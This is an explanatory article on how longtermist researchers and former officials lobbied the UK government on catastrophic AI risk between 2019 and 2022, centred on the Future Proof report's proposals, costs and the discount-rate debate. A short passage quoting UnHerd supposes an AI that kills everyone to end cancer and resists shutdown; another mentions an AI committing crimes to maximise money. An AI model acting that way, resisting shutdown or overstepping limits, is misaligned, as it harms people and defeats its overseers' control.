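# Longtermist policy advocacy to the UK government on AI risk, 2019–2022

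## Who the advocates were and whom they tried to reach

Between 2019 and 2022 a small group of researchers, former civil servants and parliamentary staff tried to persuade the UK government to plan for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. Most worked for one of five organisations: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), part of Cambridge University; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then part of Oxford; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI; and the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, which brought together sympathetic MPs and peers.

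Their best-known work is *Future Proof* (Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, 2021), a report that CLTR published in June 2021. It asked the government to invest some tens of millions of pounds in preparing for the worst things that could happen to the country. Besides AI, it covers engineered pandemics, research funding and the way Whitehall assesses risk, and several of the people involved cared at least as much about those subjects as about AI.

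### The ideas and the vocabulary

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. Cargill and John both worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In their essay collection *The Long View*, which has a foreword by Ord, they argue for a strong version of this view, that today's philanthropists have the power, and therefore the moral obligation, to protect all future generations.

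Many of the advocates, and much of their money, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. EA is not the same as longtermism, since plenty of effective altruists work on present-day poverty or disease. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page lists "some of the ideas of effective altruism" as one inspiration among several, alongside private-sector risk management and academic research on catastrophes. The EA idea it singles out is looking for problems that are important, neglected and tractable.

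The advocates' papers to government generally speak of "extreme risks", which Ord and his co-authors define as high-impact threats with global reach. These include global catastrophic risks, which could cause significant loss of life or value across the world, and existential risks, which could lead to human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Many researchers take the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so by definition none has happened yet. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave the House of Lords nearly identical definitions in its *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, because an existential catastrophe would close off the whole future. The broader term also covers disasters that a minister with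 no interest in the far future would want to avoid.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Nobody had built it in 2021, and *Future Proof* mostly uses the plainer phrase "human-level" AI. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intended, and a "non-aligned" AGI would pursue others. UnHerd (2021), an online magazine that covered *Future Proof* when it came out, gave an example that it admitted might be unrealistic, in which someone tells an enormously powerful AI to rid the world of cancer. Hacking old Soviet nuclear codes and killing everyone may be easier than solving the biochemistry, and would also end cancer. Switching the AI off may not work, because it would be less likely to reach its goal if it were off and so has a reason to resist.

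### The organisations

Mercer and Dannreuther left senior Whitehall jobs in November 2019 to set up CLTR, according to Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022). Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. The *Alpenglow Group Limited* entry at Companies House, the public register of companies, lists Mercer as a director from 11 November 2019 and Dannreuther from December 2020. The think tank was first called Alpenglow, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. By June 2021 it was publishing as CLTR, but its legal name is still Alpenglow Group Limited, so a search for its accounts or grants may turn up either name. CLTR still works from Whitehall and now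 concentrates on AI and biological threats.

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the philosopher Huw Price. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to its *About us* page, and its researchers study biological and environmental risks as well as AI. CSER was dealing with government before CLTR existed. By 2017, by its own account, its staff were meeting civil servants and had sent evidence to select committees on science and on AI. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two other research centres.

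The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was older and more philosophical. Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilisation. It counts existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment among the ideas it helped to start. Ord was a senior research fellow there, and his book *The Precipice* (2020) brought its concerns to a general readership. The institute was already in difficulty when the lobbying began in earnest. By its own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. It closed on 16 April 2024.

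GovAI studied how governments and companies should handle powerful AI and what might lead countries to cooperate over it. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it within FHI in 2018. It was still part of FHI when *Future Proof* appeared in June 2021, but became an independent non-profit later that year. Also in 2021, Dafoe took a senior post at the AI company DeepMind that Oxford would not let him combine with his university one. GovAI has since grown and now has an office in London and staff in Washington.

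The APPG for Future Generations gave the network a base in Parliament. All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no formal powers, and outsiders often staff them. Cambridge students created this one in October 2017, after a research project on how other countries represent people not yet born, and it launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018 with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk hosted its secretariat. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon then took over running it, starting with about £30,000. According to the group's *About the Secretariat* page, Hilton had spent five years as a civil servant, including time in the Treasury, and had founded Effective Altruism London. Baylon's background was in cybersecurity and foresight. In a retrospective for funders and contacts, Hilton puts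 the membership at 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 and 100 in January 2021. The group lost its only remaining staff member in early 2024 and dropped off Parliament's register that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025.

These bodies shared so many people that it is hard to treat them as separate voices. *Future Proof* has eleven named authors, including at least one from each of the five organisations: Mercer and Dannreuther from CLTR, Ord from FHI, Jess Whittlestone from CSER, Markus Anderljung from GovAI and Hilton from the APPG. CLTR's board in 2021 included Cassidy Nelson, who co-led biosecurity research at FHI, and Jade Leung, by then a policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI. Mercer and Dannreuther held affiliate posts at CSER. When the government began writing a national resilience strategy, Ord and the heads of CLTR and CSER, Mercer and Ó hÉigeartaigh, sent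 it a joint paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*.

### The government they addressed

No single office in the UK government was responsible for catastrophic risk from AI, so the advocates had several doors to knock on.

Number 10, the Prime Minister's office, has a small staff but great influence, because departments usually act on what the Prime Minister wants. Boris Johnson was Prime Minister from July 2019 until September 2022, nearly all of the period.

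The Cabinet Office is next to Number 10 and coordinates the other departments. Within it, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat planned for emergencies such as floods, pandemics and power failures. It also compiled the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the main risks to the country, and its public version, the National Risk Register. Anyone who wanted officials to plan for an AI disaster had reason to seek its inclusion in both documents, since departments and local emergency planners work from them. In 2022 the government split the secretariat into a unit for handling crises and a directorate for long-term resilience.

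The Office for AI, a joint unit of the government's business and digital departments, was responsible for AI policy. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) lists the office and both departments at its head. The office mainly worked on growth, skills and the adoption of AI by companies. Other new bodies had narrower jobs, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised on the responsible use of data and AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over AI policy in 2023, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, did not exist in any form before that year. Both now work with the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) on forecasts such as its *AI Scenarios 2030*.

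The Ministry of Defence decides how the armed forces use AI, including the uses that most worried the advocates, in weapons that select their own targets and in the computers that support nuclear command.

Select committees belong to Parliament rather than the government. A committee of MPs or peers picks a subject, invites written evidence from anyone, questions witnesses and publishes a report. The government normally replies within about two months and may reject every recommendation. The most important inquiry for the advocates was by a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning. CSER and Ord both sent it evidence. Ord's submission, *Three lines of defence*, concerned who in government should be answerable for extreme risks.

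Three sorts of people work in the departments, and they hold different powers. Civil servants are permanent and politically neutral. They gather evidence, draft options and documents, and carry out what ministers approve. On technical matters, the official who drafts a document often settles its wording. Ministers are MPs or peers appointed by the Prime Minister. They decide policy, approve strategies, argue with the Treasury for money and answer to Parliament. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, was answering to Parliament when she laid the AI strategy before the Commons (Dorries, 2021, *2021 Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

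Special advisers are political appointees who serve a particular minister and leave when that minister does. They have no formal power to make decisions or authorise spending, but they choose much of what a minister reads, and some write policy. John Bew, Johnson's special adviser on foreign affairs, was the lead author of the government's 2021 review of foreign and security policy, according to *The Integrated Review*, a commentary from Policy Exchange, the think tank where Bew had previously worked.

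### The dates

The government began its foreign and security review, the Integrated Review, in early 2020. It published the finished document, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (UK government 2021), on 16 March 2021 (Strachan 2021). In the foreword, Johnson wrote that nobody could have foreseen the Covid-19 crisis that followed the start of the review. The government also promised in the document to produce a national resilience strategy that year, but did not publish it until the week before Christmas 2022, as the Resilience Framework. Staff at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience posted a response online two days later.

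| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Cambridge students create the APPG for Future Generations |
| November 2019 | Mercer and Dannreuther set up CLTR, then called Alpenglow |
| March 2020 | The UK enters its first Covid-19 lockdown |
| 16 March 2021 | The government publishes the Integrated Review |
| 2 June 2021 | CLTR publishes *Future Proof* |
| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the National AI Strategy |
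| December 2021 | The Lords committee publishes its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* |
| June 2022 | The Ministry of Defence publishes the Defence AI Strategy |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 19 December 2022 | The government publishes the Resilience Framework |

Almost everything in the table happened before ChatGPT. In 2021, AlphaGo was the example of AI progress that Ord and his co-authors could expect any reader to know. The DeepMind program had beaten a world champion at Go five years earlier, and few people outside the field had ever used a language model. As of December 2026, AI agents write much of the software that engineers used to write by hand, and ordinary people spend large parts of their days talking to AI systems. The director's note in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) already treated this change as under way at the start of the year.

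*Future Proof* (2021) acknowledges "widespread debate and uncertainty" when it introduces human-level AI, and attributes the forecasts to "some AI experts". It also tells officials that systems already in use could contribute to an extreme risk, so that a reader who thought AGI was science fiction would still have a reason to read on.

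## The advocates' case and the AI proposals in Future Proof

In 2019, before he took up advocacy for future generations, Sam Hilton wrote notes on what a government could do about the most dangerous kinds of AI, to find out whether the work suited him. He posted them unedited in 2022 as *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, adding comments on what he had stopped believing. TAI stands for transformative AI, which could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. Hilton wrote for readers who already worried about it and skipped the question of how serious the risk was, so the notes show what one of the advocates wanted before he had to persuade anyone.

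He took the practices that keep civil nuclear power safe in Britain and worked out what each would look like for AI. A government would acknowledge the risk, make a named minister answerable for it, and fund safety research. By his estimate, a thousandth of the research councils' £3 billion budget could cover all the technical safety research then under way in the world. The government would also set up a shared record of cases in which AI systems had behaved unexpectedly, much as nuclear operators share reports of malfunctions across borders. Its assessments of catastrophic risks would look at least twenty years ahead, whereas the National Risk Register looked only five years ahead. And it would help companies such as DeepMind protect their work from theft by vetting staff and strengthening cybersecurity.

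The most ambitious proposal was an AI regulator, which Hilton modelled on the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The office is an expert body that operates at arm's length from ministers and gets nearly all its money from the sites it inspects. It sets goals and leaves each site to show how it meets them. The AI regulator would inspect samples of a company's projects and code. It would usually settle problems by talking to the company, but could enter premises and seize evidence. In specified extreme cases, a company would have to demonstrate that a system was safe before using it.

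By 2022 Hilton was less enthusiastic about much of this. He worried that government funding for AI research would speed up AI development, and that vetting staff might contribute to a race to build AI. He no longer thought a government needed to explicitly acknowledge existential risk from AI, as long as its rules for present harms would also work for worse ones. He remained "very very keen" on regulation.

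*Future Proof* came out between those two dates. Hilton contributed its chapter on risk management, and the report includes much of his list: technical experts in government, research money, a better risk register and clear responsibility. It leaves out the regulator for AI companies. None of its AI proposals would bind a company developing AI for civilian use, whereas its biosecurity chapter would require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous pathogens. The report aimed to propose actions that the government could take within twelve months, which may explain the omission, since a new regulator usually needs an Act of Parliament.

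### The case for preparing

Ord and colleagues wrote their argument so that a minister who had never heard of longtermism could accept it. They first argued that the government neglected extreme risks. As far as they knew, no public body worked only on these risks, and nobody checked whether departments' plans for them were adequate. The National Security Risk Assessment tended to leave out risks that were improbable or some way in the future. The latest National Risk Register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100 people, and the government's strategy for a flu pandemic contained no plan for a lockdown.

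In *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, a comment for the launch, Haydn Belfield and Tildy Stokes (2021) repeated Ord's estimate that the whole world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than it spends on ice cream. *Future Proof* concentrates on AI and biological threats because they are neglected. It describes climate change and nuclear war as extreme risks too, but ones that already receive far more attention from policymakers.

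Ord and colleagues put the cost of Covid to Britain in 2020 at over £300 billion. That figure is the rise in the official forecast of the government's deficit for 2020–21, from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November. It measures extra borrowing, so it leaves out the deaths and any losses the state did not cover. They compared it with the cost of their proposed programme, which was in the tens of millions and which they called an insurance policy. Chivers (2021), a science writer who covered the launch for UnHerd, calculated that the pandemic had cost 6,000 times as much as a year of everything they proposed.

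The costed AI proposals total £42.3 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of another £300 billion loss by 0.014 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.986%. A sceptic who accepts these figures has to believe that the proposals would do almost nothing or do harm.

That is a real possibility, though. Ord and colleagues gave no estimate of how much safer any measure would make the country, and nobody in 2021 could have given a well-founded one for AI. The same arithmetic would also justify many other small budgets aimed at large disasters, so it is a good reason to take the proposals seriously but a weaker reason to choose them over their rivals.

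The last part of the argument was about timing. *Future Proof* compared 2021 with 1945, when a recent catastrophe made it possible to found the NHS and the United Nations, and predicted that public concern would fade after the pandemic as immunity does after an infection. Ord gave an example of this pattern in a working paper that *Future Proof* draws on (Ord (2021), *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management*). The government added volcanic ash to its risk assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions had disrupted British life twice in two years, although evidence from the 1700s had long suggested such an event was likely. Planners who remembered swine flu had likewise prepared for flu, while countries that had been through SARS had better plans for a coronavirus.

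The advocates thought a government that answered Covid only with better pandemic planning would be repeating this mistake, so Future Proof, a report about the pandemic's aftermath, included a chapter on AI. They also feared that attention would fade. Partly for that reason, they wanted an endowment for a new risk institute, so that later ministers could not easily cut its budget, and an international spending target modelled on NATO's 2% of GDP for defence.

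### How they described the risk from AI

The researchers Jess Whittlestone, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung (then at OpenAI) contributed the AI chapter. They sorted the dangers of AI, including those of systems already in use, into three kinds.

Misuse means someone uses AI to do harm, for instance by making realistic fake videos to disrupt politics. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Structural risks develop more slowly, as widespread use of AI changes political, social and economic arrangements, for example by locking in old patterns of discrimination, causing sudden mass unemployment, or concentrating power in a few companies and states.

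None of these examples comes close to killing a tenth of humanity. Future Proof bridges the gap partly by arguing that a single failure can do more damage as vehicles and energy systems depend more on AI. That is plausible, but the report does not describe a path from any system then in use to a global catastrophe. Its case rests mostly on a short passage about human-level AI, which it treats as an extreme risk if the AI's goals do not match human objectives and values.

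*Future Proof* rated the government's attention to AI as amber, meaning that the risk received some limited attention. Green meant that a risk was already an extensive focus of policy, and red that policymakers almost entirely neglected it. The report gave the government credit for the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and several other initiatives, but complained that officials talked often about bias, transparency and accountability while spending very little on the full range of dangers that worried safety researchers. It rated biosecurity worse, at amber/red, so it did not consider AI the most neglected risk.

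*Future Proof* does not take enough care with its forecast of human-level AI. It reports that when hundreds of scientists were asked when AI would reach general human-level intelligence, "the median response was 2040". It gives no source, although a note near the front says every paper cited has a footnote. The figure matches the survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Hilton's notes cite. Müller and Bostrom both had posts at FHI, where Ord worked.

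Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to match an ordinary person in most professions, and deliberately avoided the phrase "human-level". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. *Future Proof* therefore gives the right number, 2040, but a reader would take it for the year in which scientists expected human-level AI to arrive, when it is the year by which the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence.

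The sample matters as well. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and this group's median date for an even chance was 2040. The other three groups gave later dates, with medians of 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 2050 for members of the Greek AI association, and 2050 for the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. Toby Walsh complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only those 29 were leading experts.

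Better evidence was available by 2021. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers, who gave an even chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. This was a stricter test than Müller and Bostrom's, which explains some of the difference. But the same researchers put the automation of all human jobs 120 years away, and a 75-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that no single median deserves much trust. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) also gave a date of 2060, based on a survey in late 2019, but it was published a year after *Future Proof*.

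The case for preparing does not depend on the 2040 date. Chivers distrusted these surveys because only about a third of the people asked had responded, but he pointed out that respondents gave roughly a one in six chance of an extremely bad outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. Even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, he argued, the chance of AI devastating the world in his children's lifetimes would exceed 1%. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's sample gave 8%, which a tenfold error would reduce to just under 1%, though a somewhat smaller error would leave it above. The 2040 date has held up better than the surveys it came from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that by 2023 the median in a survey of AI researchers had moved earlier, to 2047.

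### The five proposals in the AI chapter

Ord and colleagues feared that a government unable to track AI itself would always react late. They proposed spending £600,000 a year on a small team, perhaps inside the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation or the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to develop measures of how fast AI was advancing and how it was affecting society. Ord's working paper budgeted for six experts at £95,000 each, including office costs. They would track the use of AI by government, business and criminals, the movement of skilled researchers, access to computing power, and AI's effect on the likelihood of global catastrophes. The proposal also included research grants, for which nobody had estimated a cost.

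*Future Proof* proposed spending £1.5 million a year on technical expertise in government, mostly for the salaries of sixteen experts. A scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in congressional offices as advisers, would put AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service. The report also proposed permanent technical posts in the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the business department and the data protection regulator to check the safety of AI in areas such as policing, finance and critical infrastructure. Existing officials would get money to study machine learning, as the Treasury already paid some of its staff to study economics.

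Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, computers and links through which a government learns of an attack and orders a launch. They also asked it to work out how to make that promise credible to other countries, and then to press for an international agreement. They pointed to the history of nuclear near misses and argued that automation would raise the chance of an accidental launch without a matching benefit. They also recommended that Britain renounce cyber operations, even for gathering intelligence, against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Future Proof gives no cost for the proposal to keep AI out of nuclear command.

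Future Proof cited the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as having made a similar recommendation, but the commission's was much weaker. It asked the United States to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while using AI to interpret warnings of an incoming missile, which the British proposal would also forbid.

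*Future Proof* proposed that the government spend £200,000 a year on stress-testing its computer and AI systems, because developers have little reason to disclose flaws in their own work. The government would employ friendly hackers to attack the systems by finding weaknesses in software and hardware and by tricking staff. They would do this during development, at regular intervals while a system was in use, and once more before its retirement. Military exercises would include such attacks. Ord's working paper allots two officials to all of this, so the sum makes sense only as the cost of starting the practice.

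**A new definition of lethal autonomous weapons (no cost given).** The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, and act to bring about a desired result. Ord and colleagues objected that this was close to requiring human-level intelligence and that no system then in development would qualify. A government using the definition could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons while buying ones that other countries would call autonomous, and its diplomats would mean something different by the term than their counterparts in United Nations arms-control negotiations. They asked for a definition closer to those of other governments but did not suggest wording.

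### The AI proposals in the other chapters

By far the largest request, £35 million a year, is in the chapter on research, to which Haydn Belfield of CSER contributed. The money would provide free or cheap computing for "socially beneficial" uses of AI and for research on safety, security and alignment. Many recent breakthroughs in machine learning had needed more computing power than a university could afford. Future Proof argues that this had skewed research towards short-term aims, and Ord's working paper gives the example of getting more people to click on advertisements. The United States was looking into a similar scheme.

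It is unclear how much of this money would have gone to safety, because *Future Proof* does not divide it among the uses it lists, which include medical diagnosis, cutting carbon emissions and open-source alternatives to companies' AI models. Hilton later worried that public funding meant for safety might end up making AI more powerful, a concern that applies most to this item.

Next to it is a request for more money for safety research itself, with no sum attached. It names four subjects:

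- Alignment research looks for ways of training AI to pursue what people want. Ord's example of the problem is a system told to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do it.
- Robustness research tries to make systems behave well in situations that differ from their training, including ones that an opponent has contrived to mislead them.
- Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside a trained model, so that people can judge when to trust it.
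- Assurance research looks for ways of establishing that a system is reliable enough for something like a power grid, since the usual engineering tests mostly do not work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

*Future Proof* justified this research partly on commercial grounds, arguing that countries and companies would want to buy safe systems and that Britain could supply them.

The remaining AI proposal, in Hilton's chapter on risk management, is to spend £5 million a year on a new Defence Software Safety Authority. The Defence Safety Authority already had branches for land systems, explosives, medical services and nuclear safety. The new body would regulate military systems that used AI. In the working paper, Ord suggested questions that officials should ask before buying such a system, such as what would happen to the country's defence if every system of that type failed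 at once. He also wanted the people who had argued for an experimental system to remain personally accountable for it throughout its life.

Hilton's chapter also contains the proposal that would have changed Whitehall most, the "three lines of defence". It adapts a model that many companies, especially in finance, use to manage risk. Small units inside departments would manage particular extreme risks day to day. A Chief Risk Officer with a supporting office would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the whole arrangement. Ord costed it at £8.26 million a year and wanted eight units to start with, including an AI unit of three officials in the business department. Half of the money was a fund that the Chief Risk Officer could spend on first steps. *The world needs a chief risk officer*, an Axios news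 article from the week of the launch, calls the Chief Risk Officer role the most important idea in the report.

### What the AI proposals would cost

| Proposal | Yearly cost in *Future Proof* | Yearly cost in Ord's working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress | £600,000 | £570,000 |
| Technical experts in government | £1.5m | £1.62m |
| No AI in nuclear command | None given | Zero |
| Lifetime stress-testing | £200,000 | £202,000 |
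| New definition of autonomous weapons | None given | Zero |
| Free computing for research | £35m | Not costed |
| AI safety research | None given | Not costed |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | £5m | £538,000 |
| **Total of priced items** | **£42.3m** | **£2.93m** |

The free computing makes up 83% of the *Future Proof* total. Without it, the AI programme comes to £7.3 million a year, mostly for the defence software body. The body's cost had risen more than ninefold from the working paper, without explanation. Ord had budgeted for six officials, which seems few for a regulator of military software, so the larger figure may be more realistic.

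Adding the Chief Risk Officer's £8.3 million to these numbers would count some money twice, because Ord's fund for first steps already covers the tracking team, the technical experts, the stress-testers and a small version of the defence software body. The yearly costs in *Future Proof* add up to £53.4 million, or just over £49 million without this overlap, which is close to Chivers's figure of under £50 million.

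### Where longtermism comes in

*Future Proof* does not use the word "longtermism", and hardly any of its proposals depend on the idea, since an accidental nuclear launch or a faulty weapon would kill people alive today. Ord was more open in his working paper, where he wrote that the stakes of an existential catastrophe were uniquely high because it would affect potential future citizens as well as present ones.

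This view may also have influenced the choice of subjects. The stated reason for concentrating on AI and biology was that policymakers neglected them. But Ord had also roughly estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a century: one in ten for unaligned AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. *Future Proof* gives only the combined figure of one in six. Someone who ranked risks by deaths in the next few decades might well have put nuclear war and climate change much higher.

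The far future comes to the surface most plainly in a technical request to the Treasury. Officials compare the costs and benefits of policies using a manual called the Green Book, which tells them to discount: to count a benefit for less the later it arrives. A UK government policy paper gives the formula for the yearly rate:

r = δ + L + (μ × g)

Here δ, at 0.5%, is pure time preference, the amount by which people value something less simply because it comes later. L, at 1%, allows for unpredictable catastrophes and upheavals. The last term, μg, reflects an expectation that people will be richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. It multiplies g, the expected growth in consumption per person (2%), by μ, a measure of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which the Treasury sets at 1. The total is 3.5%.

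Small differences in the discount rate have a very large effect over a century. At a flat 3.5% a year, a benefit of £1 billion in 100 years is worth about £32 million today. Ord and colleagues asked the Treasury to set δ to zero, which would lower the rate to 3%. At a flat 3%, the same benefit is worth about £52 million.

However, the Treasury's Green Book rate is not flat. It falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, which makes the £1 billion worth about £51 million, nearly the same as a flat 3% would over a century. Ord and colleagues gave only the 3.5% figure, but they evidently knew of the schedule, since they asked for the rate to decline more quickly in the long run. If the Treasury also took half a point off each step, the benefit would be worth about £83 million.

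Setting δ to zero would count a person's welfare the same whenever that person lives, a premise of longtermism that many other people also accept. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose work underlies the Treasury's formula, rejected pure time preference in 1928. *Future Proof* defended the change as fairness to children and grandchildren.

The advocates also objected, on economic rather than ethical grounds, that the Treasury's discounting formula assumes growth. After a great disaster, people might be poorer than they are today. An extra pound would then be worth more to them, so discounting at 3.5% would understate the value of protecting them. The advocates asked the Treasury to acknowledge that the formula does not work for such cases.

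HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, still sets the main discount rate at 3.5% for short-term proposals. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, officials appraising very long-term projects now calculate results with δ at zero as well as at 0.5%. This gives ministers the figure the advocates wanted them to see, as a check on the standard result.

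## How the advocates built relationships in government

Officials could have carried out many of the proposals in *Future Proof* without a vote in Parliament or a change in public opinion. A government can rewrite a definition or add a line to a risk assessment with little more than a persuaded official and a minister who does not object. The advocates therefore put most of their effort into helping the people who draft such documents, and much less into campaigning.

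In its *Annual Report 2021*, CLTR describes its work as helping governments and other institutions improve their processes and decisions. According to the EA Forum wiki, this includes advising officials, running workshops and "red-teaming" policies, which means looking for ways a plan could fail. CLTR also helps experts take up posts in government. None of this needs publicity, and publicity would make some of it harder, because officials who ask outsiders to find flaws in a draft do not want those flaws reported in the press.

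### CSER's advice to its own researchers

Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes of CSER, the Cambridge centre, wrote *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* to teach their colleagues how to influence policy. They surveyed nine CSER researchers who had experience of this and held long interviews with six. They also spoke more briefly to one policymaker and one "science-policy broker", whose job is to connect academics with officials, and ran a two-hour focus group with 26 people from the centre. The study is undated, but it mentions the run-up to the COP26 climate summit of November 2021 and uses CLTR's earlier name, Alpenglow.

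One of its six worked examples is about advising the Cabinet Office. A researcher receives an invitation or proposes a topic, then goes to an organisation such as Alpenglow for introductions and training. The researcher settles the agenda in advance, and in the meeting follows a script, avoids improvising and watches the time. Afterwards, the researcher should ask for the "action notes", which list what officials have agreed to do.

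Much of the advice concerns timing. Researchers should track upcoming consultations and treaty meetings so that their findings arrive while officials can still use them. An expert on biological weapons, for example, should offer advice around July, because the countries in the Biological Weapons Convention meet every December. Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest getting to know political advisers for short-term advocacy and civil servants for long-term advocacy. Civil servants usually stay in government longer than advisers.

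They also want researchers to present their proposals in a "palatable" way, by cutting academic jargon and showing politicians that a policy will not lose them votes and how it might help their legacy. Researchers should make clear when a number is only an estimate, because officials may react badly if they learn that a figure they thought was calculated was a guess. *Future Proof* ran this risk with its date of 2040 for human-level AI.

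To build trust, the study recommends regular contact with policymakers, including inviting them to the centre's fortnightly meetings. For a workshop on biological weapons, CSER invited the people involved in the negotiations and used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Rios Rojas and colleagues also asked their policymaker and their broker, "What made you trust this academic?", but did not publish the answers.

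The study is good evidence of what practitioners believed, but it does little to establish that they were right. It draws its lessons from six engagements that CSER counted as successes, without comparing them with failed attempts or public campaigns. Both the policymaker and the broker had ties to CSER. The study's checklist includes press releases, videos and speaking at events run by groups such as Extinction Rebellion, so CSER did not object to publicity in principle.

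Rios Rojas and colleagues admit that officials never use some of the advice, and that its effects can be hard to trace or claim credit for. They also wanted staff to discuss where "providing information" ends and "lobbying" begins. CSER was less cautious in its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades university research. It claimed that its "research and lobbying activity" had led governments and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and to take measures against it. The exercise rewards universities for effects outside academia, so CSER had a reason to put its case strongly.

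### People who knew Whitehall

CLTR's founders could follow this advice more easily than most academics because both had worked in government. Mercer had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the private office of the international development secretary, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer* page. He had previously helped run a London public affairs consultancy whose clients included the Gates Foundation. Dannreuther had also worked in the international development department, and at CLTR she managed relations with academics.

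Their timing also helped. They set up the think tank four months before the first lockdown. Dannreuther told Prospect that, at the time, people often "didn't know all that much about these topics", and that the pandemic had given many more of them personal experience of an extreme risk. That experience may have done more to get the advocates access to government than anything they did themselves.

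While she was still an official, Dannreuther co-founded HIPE, the High Impact Policy Engine. CSER describes it as a grassroots organisation inside government that uses data and evidence to help civil servants get the most impact from their careers. It offered workshops, events, research and one-to-one coaching, and later took the name Impactful Government Careers, according to the EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers (organization)* entry. A careers service like this could affect policy without lobbying, by changing where sympathetic people work. For example, an official who moves to the team that writes the national risk assessment will have a say in what goes into it.

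In *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (April 2023), Tiratelli, a sociologist and critic of the movement, reported that a civil servant on a career break ran the service with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. He also wrote that the service had helped to start informal networks of civil servants interested in longtermism. He described it as part of a "revolving door" between research centres and the civil service, but named no policy that changed because of it.

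Some officials who shared these ideas found their position awkward. One wrote in *Ideological tensions as an Effective Altruist in the civil service* (2022) that a civil servant can have enormous impact, arguably much more than in the alternatives, but that the job clashes with the movement's outlook. Civil servants support the government of the day, whatever their own priorities. *How to change a system from the inside*, a guide that UK civil servants wrote for their colleagues, covers changes to an organisation's rules and culture. It quotes with approval the advice that people often need no permission to do something useful outside their job description. Officials can improve a form this way without causing trouble, but changing a department's priorities is a minister's job.

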